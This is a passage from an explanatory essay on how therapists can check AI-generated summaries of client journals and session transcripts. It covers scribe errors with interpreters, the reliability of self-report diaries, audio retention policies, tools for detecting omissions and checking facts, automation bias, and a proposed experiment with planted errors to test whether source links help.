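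| Interpreter errors repeated in the note | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| In the patient's words | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| In the clinician's words | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Total | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

One patient said in Spanish that he didn't hear well and sometimes had a ringing in his ear. The interpreter mentioned only the ringing, and scribe A wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems". A few such cases are open to interpretation, and a stricter count would lower the totals to nine and 11. The exact rates mean little because there were only 20 errors and the software dates from August 2025.

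The scribes sometimes caught details the interpreter had left out. Scribe A recorded a child's wheezing, which the interpreter hadn't mentioned, so it must have picked this up from the Spanish. The recording therefore contained evidence that the interpreter's version was incomplete, but a clinician who speaks only English couldn't have used that evidence, even with a link to the exact second.

### What clients write, and when they write it

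A client's journal has one author and probably little pasted text, but it has other weaknesses. The client decides what to mention and describes it from her own point of view. She may write days after the event, and she knows her therapist will read it.

In an experiment first published in 2002, Arthur Stone and colleagues measured how far people's accounts of their own diary-keeping can be trusted. *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* (2003) reports it more fully. The researchers asked people with chronic pain to record their pain at three set times a day for 21 days. Some used an electronic diary that time-stamped each entry. The others wrote the time on paper cards in a binder, and hidden sensors logged when they opened the binder.

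The paper group handed in cards for 90% of the set times, supposedly completed within 15 minutes of each. The sensors showed that only 11% could have been completed within that window. Allowing 45 minutes on either side raised the figure to only 20%, according to PharmaVoice, a trade magazine. On 32% of the days nobody opened the binder, yet the participants handed in more than 90% of the cards for those days, which they must have filled in on other days.

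The group using the electronic diary completed 94% of its entries on time. The diary also had features designed to encourage use, so the time stamps alone don't explain the difference. Some of the researchers had ties to Invivodata, a company that supplied electronic diaries for clinical trials.

Later research was more favorable to paper diaries. In the first of three studies in *Paper or plastic?* (2006), signals at random times prompted people to write, and the times they reported matched the signals too closely to have been invented. The other two studies found that paper and electronic diaries yielded largely equivalent data. People therefore don't always fake their times, and a late entry isn't necessarily worthless, but a handwritten time is still weak evidence of when someone wrote the entry.

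Therapists will be familiar with clients who leave their homework until just before a session. Suppose a client fills in a week of mood ratings on Thursday night, before Friday's session. A summary reports that her mood "rose steadily from Monday" and links to all seven ratings. Every link is correct, but she rated the whole week in one evening, and the rise may owe a good deal to how she felt that night.

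A therapist can spot late entries if the app shows when the client wrote each one as well as which day it describes. In a study of Parkinson's disease, *mHealth and wearable technology should replace motor diaries*, 34 people used an electronic diary with a slot for every half hour. Eighteen of them typically responded about an hour late, while another 15 took more than four hours on average and skipped more entries. The electronic format let the researchers see these delays but didn't prevent them.

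A time stamp can't show whether an entry is honest. A client may rate her mood a seven at nine o'clock every evening because she doesn't want her therapist to worry. She may also leave out her drinking altogether, and a summary that accurately reflects her entries would then omit it too.

Data from a watch or phone are less exposed to this, since they don't depend on what the client chooses to tell. If Nora writes that she slept four hours and her watch records six and a half, the therapist can ask about the difference but can't assume the watch is right, because it infers sleep from signals such as movement and can mistake lying still for sleeping. It also can't measure whether Nora felt rested. Device data would be excellent evidence for some questions. A phone's location could show that the client in the dinner example was at the restaurant on Tuesday night, but few clients would want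 their therapist to have it.

### Wrong values and one-sided accounts

If a laboratory reports a potassium level of 5.9 when the true level is 4.2, the result is wrong, and a second blood test can show it. Suppose Nora writes about her sister, "Jess can't stand me any more." She may be mistaken, but the entry is still good evidence of how Nora saw things that day, which may be more useful in therapy than knowing how Jess felt.

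The same entry can therefore be strong support for one statement and weak support for another:

| Statement in the summary | What Nora's entry contributes |
|---|---|
| "Nora believes that Jess can't stand her." | Direct evidence |
| "Jess can't stand Nora." | One side of a quarrel |

Both statements would link to the same sentence, and software that compares wording would probably accept either. The second repeats what Nora wrote and leaves out only that it is her opinion, so it isn't a misreading like the mix-up over which sister stopped speaking to the other. A therapist who has read ten such statements may start the session with a firm view of a woman she has never met.

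Journals also contain factual claims, such as "took my tablets every day" or "only two glasses of wine". These can be wrong in the same way as a lab result, and clients have more reason to distort them. The pain patients falsely claimed to have filled in their cards on time, even though they had nothing obvious to gain. A psychiatrist deciding whether a drug has failed needs to know whether the client actually took it, so "she sees herself as taking it regularly" is not enough.

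Unlike most readers of hospital notes, a therapist has ready access to the person who wrote the entries, the client. Miller reports that Michael Wang advises physicians who doubt a passage to identify its author and confirm it with that person. In a hospital, this may mean tracing a sentence back through six notes to a doctor who has since moved away. A therapist can ask the client at their next appointment.

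Therapists can also share their notes with clients. OpenNotes' *How to get the most out of mental health notes* describes shared notes as a "cross-check" on whether client and therapist agree about what they discussed. A therapist could likewise show the client an AI summary at the start of a session. Nora, for example, would see at once that it had the quarrel with Jess the wrong way round.

But Nora's answer is another self-report, so it is no more independent of her than the journal is. If the sisters have made up by Friday, she may remember the quarrel as a small one. That wouldn't make the 19 March entry an error, because the two accounts describe how she felt on different days. A client who kept her drinking out of her journal can also keep it out of the conversation. Asking clients is therefore an excellent way to check whether a summary reflects what they wrote and meant, but a much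 weaker way to check what happened.

### Sources that the therapist never sees

In the cases so far, the therapist could open the source entry, but some products don't let her. Grow Therapy, a US mental health provider, offers a journaling feature in which AI turns a client's reflections into a list of topics, such as "work stress". The client can edit the list, send it to her therapist or delete it. The company's help page says that therapists may see shared topics, completed worksheets and conversations held with its coaching feature outside private mode, but it doesn't mention full journal entries. Fierce Healthcare's *Grow Therapy rolls out AI-powered journaling to support engagement between sessions* presents this limit as a benefit, since therapists get context "without being overwhelmed by entire entries".

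This design moves the checking from the therapist to the client, who knows best what she meant and can strike out a topic the AI made up. Grow Therapy also told Fierce Healthcare that it was looking at human reviewers and automated tests to rate the summaries. But the therapist can't compare the topics with the client's writing, and "family" or "sleep" would give the therapist little idea of what to look for. If Nora's list left out her entry about not wanting to be alive, because the AI missed it or because Nora removed it, her therapist couldn't look for it in the journal.

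There is a good argument for accepting that risk, because a client who controls what her therapist sees may write things she would otherwise keep out of the journal. Clients also keep access to their journaling history, according to Fierce Healthcare, so Nora could open an entry in the session and read it aloud. ReachLink's *Using the journal feature* describes a stricter arrangement, in which only the client can see the journal and may choose to share insights from it in a session.

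Session recordings are often deleted, so no one can go back to them. Berries, an AI scribe for therapists, states that it retains no audio. According to its privacy page, it holds the recording until the therapist completes the note and then deletes it automatically. Spring Health's *How Your Session Recording Is (and Isn't) Used* tells clients that the company deletes the audio as soon as it has a transcript. Upheal deletes recordings by default, while Klarify keeps them for two weeks.

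| Product | How long the company keeps the audio | What happens to the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Berries | Until the therapist completes the note | The therapist can keep it, delete it or set it to disappear after 30 days |
| Spring Health | Until the transcript is ready | Clients can't obtain it through an access request |
| Upheal | Not kept, by default | The practice can keep or delete it |
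| Klarify | 14 days | Stays until the user deletes it |

These are the companies' own descriptions, and customers can change some of the settings. For instance, Berries' *How to disable the 30 day auto deletion* shows therapists how to keep notes and transcripts indefinitely.

A transcript is a useful source, but software wrote it too. If a client says "I'm not sleeping" and the software transcribes it as "I'm now sleeping", the note will record that the client's sleep has recovered, and the linked transcript will match the note. Only the audio could show what the client said. Once the audio is deleted, the therapist can only rely on memory or ask the client. If an appointment used an interpreter and the software transcribed only the English, deleting the audio also removes the patient's original words.

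Spring Health says it collects transcripts only for administrative purposes and doesn't release them to clients or for legal purposes. This protects clients from having their words read out in court, but a client who believes a note misquotes her can't use the transcript to prove it.

There is still a strong case for deleting recordings. Michigan Public's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* describes how Molly Quinn, a librarian in Arkansas, asked for time to research an AI note-taker her therapist had mentioned. Partway through that session, she realised that the therapist was already recording. "I felt completely violated," she said, and she found another therapist. Systems can comply fully with US health privacy law and still suffer major breaches, as Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, points out in the same report, and a recording can't be stolen from a company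 that has already deleted it.

Marisa Cohen, a therapist in New York, worries that clients may change what they disclose if they know something else is listening. She also worries that if a clinician doesn't check an AI note meticulously, an error will enter the client's record, which a court may later demand. Keeping a complete archive of sessions would let therapists check each note against what the client said, but if clients hold back because of the archive, even accurate notes will reflect a less honest conversation.

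How long a source should be kept depends on when someone is likely to need it. A therapist can best check a note on the day she writes it, while she still remembers the session. A recording kept until she signs the note could be enough for that, if the product lets her play it back. Klarify's 14-day retention period would also cover the next weekly session, when the client might say, "That's not what I told you." Neither would help a client who first reads her notes a year later, during a custody dispute, and finds a sentence she is sure she never said.

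## What would make checking work better, and how could it be tested?

Even with every source available, a therapist may open few links, and no link leads to what the summary left out. Software could do part of the checking, or the therapist could change what she reads and when.

### Listing what the summary left out

A program that looks for omissions checks whether the summary covers each entry in the record. Since a good summary leaves out most of the record, the program also has to estimate which missing sentences matter.

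Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, derived that estimate from summaries of hospital stays that clinicians had written themselves. A language model compared 2.9 million sentences from the notes on 5,000 stays with these summaries and labelled each sentence according to whether the summary reflected it. A smaller model then learned to predict the labels. For a new stay, it ranks every sentence by how likely a clinician would be to include it. The software keeps the top 100, and a language model removes those that the AI summary already covers:

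likely omissions = 100 highest-ranked sentences − sentences the summary covers

Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 AI summaries. They also reviewed candidates from a version in which a language model, GPT-5-mini, rated the importance of every sentence:

| Clinicians who confirmed the omission | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini rates every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 71 (28.4%) | 17 (6.8%) |
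| Only one | 70 (28.0%) | 66 (26.4%) |
| Neither | 109 (43.6%) | 167 (66.8%) |

The 28.4% confirmation rate amounts to nearly three confirmed omissions per summary, and 24 of the 25 summaries had at least one. The software took less than 20 seconds per summary and cost an average of 3 to 13 cents.

The reviewers had not treated these patients, and each candidate came with an AI-written explanation of its context, which may have made some candidates seem more important. Lin and colleagues didn't measure what share of all important omissions the software found. That would have required clinicians to read the full records, about 580 sentences per stay.

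The main objection is that the list gives a busy reader more to do. At 15 seconds per candidate, a therapist would spend 20 minutes a day checking ten candidates for each of eight clients, and most of the candidates would be false alarms or debatable. Listing five per client would halve the time. In the hospital test, the top five candidates included 39 of the 71 omissions that both clinicians confirmed.

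Too many alerts can make a safety tool useless. UCSF's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of CITE (Clinical Inference Tethered to Evidence)* describes an earlier trial, with null results, of a rule-based system that raised roughly 30 or more flags per appointment. The system that replaced it checks AI-written care plans for only a few kinds of hazard, such as a drug that conflicts with the patient's allergies or a high-risk medication missing from the plan. The planned trial of 240 patients will measure flags per appointment as a main outcome, alongside accuracy.

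A version of OmitEHR for therapy would need thousands of journals with summaries by therapists, and few clinics have those. It would also learn therapists' habits, including what they tend to overlook. Nora's explicit statement on 7 April that she didn't want to be alive would probably rank high, but "they'd all manage fine without me" might not. A journal is short enough for a language model to rate every sentence with little compute, but that method did much worse in the hospital test.

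### A second model that checks each claim

Software can also check the statements in the summary. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that splits an AI answer into small claims and checks each against source documents. The method would split the statement that Nora missed a friend's birthday because she feared being judged into two claims, and so check the missed birthday separately from the invented reason.

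In a randomised oncology trial, Adams, Marx and colleagues tested atomic fact-checking, which breaks an AI treatment recommendation into claims and links each one to a guideline. The 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings of their trust in the recommendations. The share who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5% with atomic fact-checking. More traditional explanations also increased trust, but by much less.

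The trial measured trust, not how many errors clinicians caught. More trust is an improvement if the recommendations are right, but a checker could increase trust just as much by reassuring clinicians about wrong ones. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), a randomised evaluation of a urology chatbot that shows its source passages, also focuses on trust.

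A second model may also share the first one's blind spots. Suppose a model makes 20 errors across many summaries and a checker catches 80% of them. Four errors remain. Now suppose that ten of the 20 come from ambiguous entries that the checker tends to misread in the same way, so that it catches only 20% of those:

errors remaining = 10 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 10

Using a model from another company might reduce the overlap, but an unclear journal entry can mislead both models.

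A checker can also look better than it is because most statements in a good summary are true. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of how people check data-based articles, an automatic checker agreed with the researchers on 44 of 45 verdicts about true claims, but on only about a third of the other 34. Its overall agreement was 71%. The verdicts covered just six claims, so the exact rates mean little, but developers should report a checker's accuracy on true and false statements separately.

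Checking with fixed rules can avoid a second model's blind spots. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) split summaries and health records into small claims, then compared them using a measure of similarity and tests for numbers, negation and the order of events. On 3,786 claims from 104 summaries, the program had 0.89 precision and 0.82 recall. Rules like these could catch "slept four hours" turning into "slept seven hours", but they can't determine whether an unanswered phone call is a sign of withdrawal.

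Neither approach helps if the source itself is wrong. heise online's *Medical False Statements* reports on a study in which language models were highly susceptible to false information in clinical texts. The researchers conclude that AI fact-checking alone is not enough.

### Showing the evidence for and against

For the statement about Nora's sleep, a tool could display "four entries support this, 11 conflict", with the dates of each. That would show that the link to 11 March is outdated. The software would have to compare each statement with every entry to produce these counts, which means 840 comparisons for 20 statements and 42 daily entries.

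The counts could mislead, though. Seven mood ratings that a client filled in on one evening would look like seven separate pieces of evidence. One entry about wanting to die matters more than ten cheerful ones, but a count would weight them all equally. If a model decides which entries support a statement, it can repeat the same mistake across many entries, and the high count would look like strong agreement.

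A recent experiment shows how apparent evidence might falsely reassure people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI answer with passages from its sources. They rated whether each passage supported the AI answer and could change their own answer. Because they had to rate every passage, the experiment largely avoided the problem of people not opening links to sources.

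Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but physicians who started with the right answer sometimes gave it up when the AI was wrong. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the passages supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

These groups are small. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have accepted the answer first and then read the passage as supporting it. Either way, looking at the source didn't protect them. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing designs that indicate whether a source proves an answer or only covers the same subject. For a therapist, this could mean marking the entry about the missed birthday as "confirms that she stayed at home; gives no reason".

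A tool could instead hide statements that have weak support. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a similar idea by withholding some AI predictions from clinicians. According to its full title, this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. In a therapy summary, hiding a weakly supported statement about risk would remove a possible warning, so it seems safer to show the statement and mark it as uncertain.

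### Forming a view before reading the summary

A therapist who begins with the summary reads the entries with its claims already in mind. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether it helps to make a judgment before seeing the AI's. They randomly assigned 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs either before or after seeing an AI suggestion. Everyone could then reconsider.

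The evidence that order matters is weaker than the publicity suggests. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article about the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, states that clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first became "noticeably more likely to defer to it". In the preprint, when the AI explained itself in words, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI first. But in the full analysis, deference did not differ significantly (in the statistical sense) between the two orders for either physicians or the public, and final accuracy was about the same.

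The measure of deference is also crude, because a difficult task can produce the same results as deference. Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. Working alone, the physicians named the correct condition first only 11.5% of the time. A physician with that success rate would get two cases in a row wrong about 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885) without any AI.

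Other studies don't clearly favour either order. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians use an AI system for diagnosis. They report accuracy of 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave a second opinion, and 75% with conventional resources. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), the five physicians who made their own diagnosis first ended up agreeing with the AI more than the six who used it throughout. With so few physicians, the difference may reflect who was in each group.

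If a therapist does write down her view first, the tool should leave it out of the model's prompt. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports on a sample of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues. The AI's diagnoses fully overlapped with the clinician's three initial ones in 48% of cases when the AI came second, compared with 3% when it came first, even though the developers had told it to reason independently. A therapist who sees her own view repeated this way may think it has been independently confirmed.

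Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes the idea of having users state a hypothesis before seeing the AI's suggestion. A therapist can't have a view on entries she hasn't read, but she could write a question, such as "Is she sleeping better?", before opening the summary. This takes seconds and gives her something specific to look for.

A more thorough method is to read the latest week of entries first and use the summary for the older ones. This takes about 4.4 minutes per client. Before the session on 13 April, Nora's therapist would find the entry of 7 April and see that Nora's sleep had not improved. Reading only the latest three entries would take less than two minutes but would miss that entry. The case for reading first doesn't depend much on the experiments about order, because the therapist gains information that the summary may have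 left out.

### Checking the statements that matter most

A therapist who can't check everything could check every statement about risk, medication or change, plus a few others at random. Clinical trials already divide their checking similarly. Suppose a summary has 20 statements, five of which fall into these categories, and the therapist picks two of the other 15 at random. At 15 seconds each, the seven checks would take less than two minutes per client, or 14 minutes for eight clients.

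The random checks are more useful for judging the tool than for protecting one client. If one of the other 15 statements is false, two random checks have only a 13% chance of including it. But a therapist with 40 appointments a week would make 80 random checks. If she found no errors in 80, a common rule of thumb gives an upper limit for the error rate:

upper limit ≈ 3 / number of checks = 3 / 80 ≈ 4%

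This covers only errors she would recognise when she follows the link. The software should also choose the random statements, because a person in a hurry tends to pick short ones.

This approach would miss some serious errors. The therapist wouldn't check the invented reason for missing the birthday, because it isn't about risk, medication or change, although it could steer the therapy in the wrong direction. The therapist would check the statement about sleep, but the linked entry would seem to confirm it. For statements about change, the therapist should therefore open the most recent relevant entry as well as the linked one.

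Warnings that the summary omits need a different check, because the therapist has no statement to select. Searching the journal for words such as "alive", "die" and "hurt myself" would take a few seconds and find Nora's entry of 7 April, but it would miss "they'd all manage fine without me". If the summary shows "No data" under risk, the therapist could run this search or read the latest week of entries, but a search with no results wouldn't prove that the client is safe.

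### An experiment with planted errors

To find out whether source links help therapists catch errors, researchers could invent five clients, each with three weeks of journal entries and a summary of 20 statements. Each summary would contain one of the five faults from Nora's case: a wrong total, an outdated trend, a reversed role, an invented reason or a missing disclosure of risk. The researchers could rotate the faults among the clients so that an easy journal didn't always contain the same fault.

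Each therapist would see 100 statements, four of them false, plus one omission. That error rate is much closer to a good tool's than the rates in the experiments where a fifth to a half of the AI's answers were wrong. The researchers could warn therapists that AI summaries sometimes contain mistakes, as a real product's maker would, without revealing how many they had planted.

They would randomly assign therapists to three groups:

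- Summaries with source links.
- The same summaries without links, with the entries in a separate folder.
- The entries alone.

The group without links must still be able to open the source entries. Otherwise the experiment would test the effect of having access to the source rather than the effect of the links.

Therapists would get ten minutes per client to prepare for a session and correct the summary for the client's record. Afterwards, with the material closed, all three groups would answer questions such as "Who stopped speaking to whom?" These answers are needed because therapists who read only the entries have no summary to correct. The researchers would record four things:

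| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Errors caught | Planted faults that the therapist corrects, or facts she gets right in the questions |
| False alarms | True statements that she marks as wrong |
| Links opened | Separate counts for true and false statements |
| Minutes spent | Time on each client, up to the limit |

Links can't lead therapists to the omission, so the first two groups should find it about equally often. If the therapists with links found it less often, the links might have made the summary seem more complete than it was.

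The number of therapists depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose therapists catch 50% of the faults without links and 70% with them. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the standard approximation is:

observations per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

Each therapist supplies five observations, but these are not independent, because a careful therapist will tend to catch several faults. If the correlation between one therapist's results is 0.2, the researchers need more observations by a factor of:

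1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8

They would therefore need 90 × 1.8 / 5, or about 33 therapists per group. Rounding up to 35 would let seven therapists in each group see each of the five arrangements of faults, for a total of 105 therapists across the three groups.

A rise of 20 percentage points may be too optimistic. Of the five faults, links are likely to help mainly with the reversed role and the invented reason. If they help with only those two, therapists would have to go from catching half of them to catching all of them for the overall rate to reach 70%. If they caught 75% of those two, the overall rate would be only 60%. Detecting a smaller improvement takes far more therapists:

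| Errors caught with links (50% without) | Therapists per group, correlation 0.2 | Therapists per group, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 33 | 47 |
| 65% | 60 | 87 |
| 60% | 139 | 200 |

The higher correlation is quite possible, because most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a link while others opened one every time. A small pilot could estimate the correlation before the researchers decide on a sample size. They should also specify in advance that the main comparison is links versus no links, since giving equal weight to all three comparisons between groups would require more people.

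The study would need fewer therapists if each one worked both with and without links. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) used a similar design, in which 101 physicians each worked on six cases, two with conventional resources, two with an AI chat tool and two with any resource they liked, in a balanced order. But a therapist who had just used links might search the entries more carefully once the links were gone, so separate groups would better isolate the effect of the links.

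The study also excluded physicians with extreme working times, such as less than a minute per case. A study of how therapists check summaries should keep those who rush, because some will rush in practice.

The same materials could test the remedies. One new group could get a list of five likely omissions, and another could read the latest week of entries before the summary. Researchers could also vary the quality of the links, as Chanda and colleagues propose, by pairing true and false statements with entries that support them, contradict them or merely share their topic. If therapists accepted false statements more often when a link led to an entry on the same topic than when there was no link, that would be direct evidence that links can give false reassurance.

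A single session can't show what happens once therapists are used to the tool. The researchers could invite the same therapists back after two months of regular use and test them on new invented clients, with the same kinds of planted errors. If the therapists opened fewer links and caught fewer errors, that would suggest familiarity had made them less careful.
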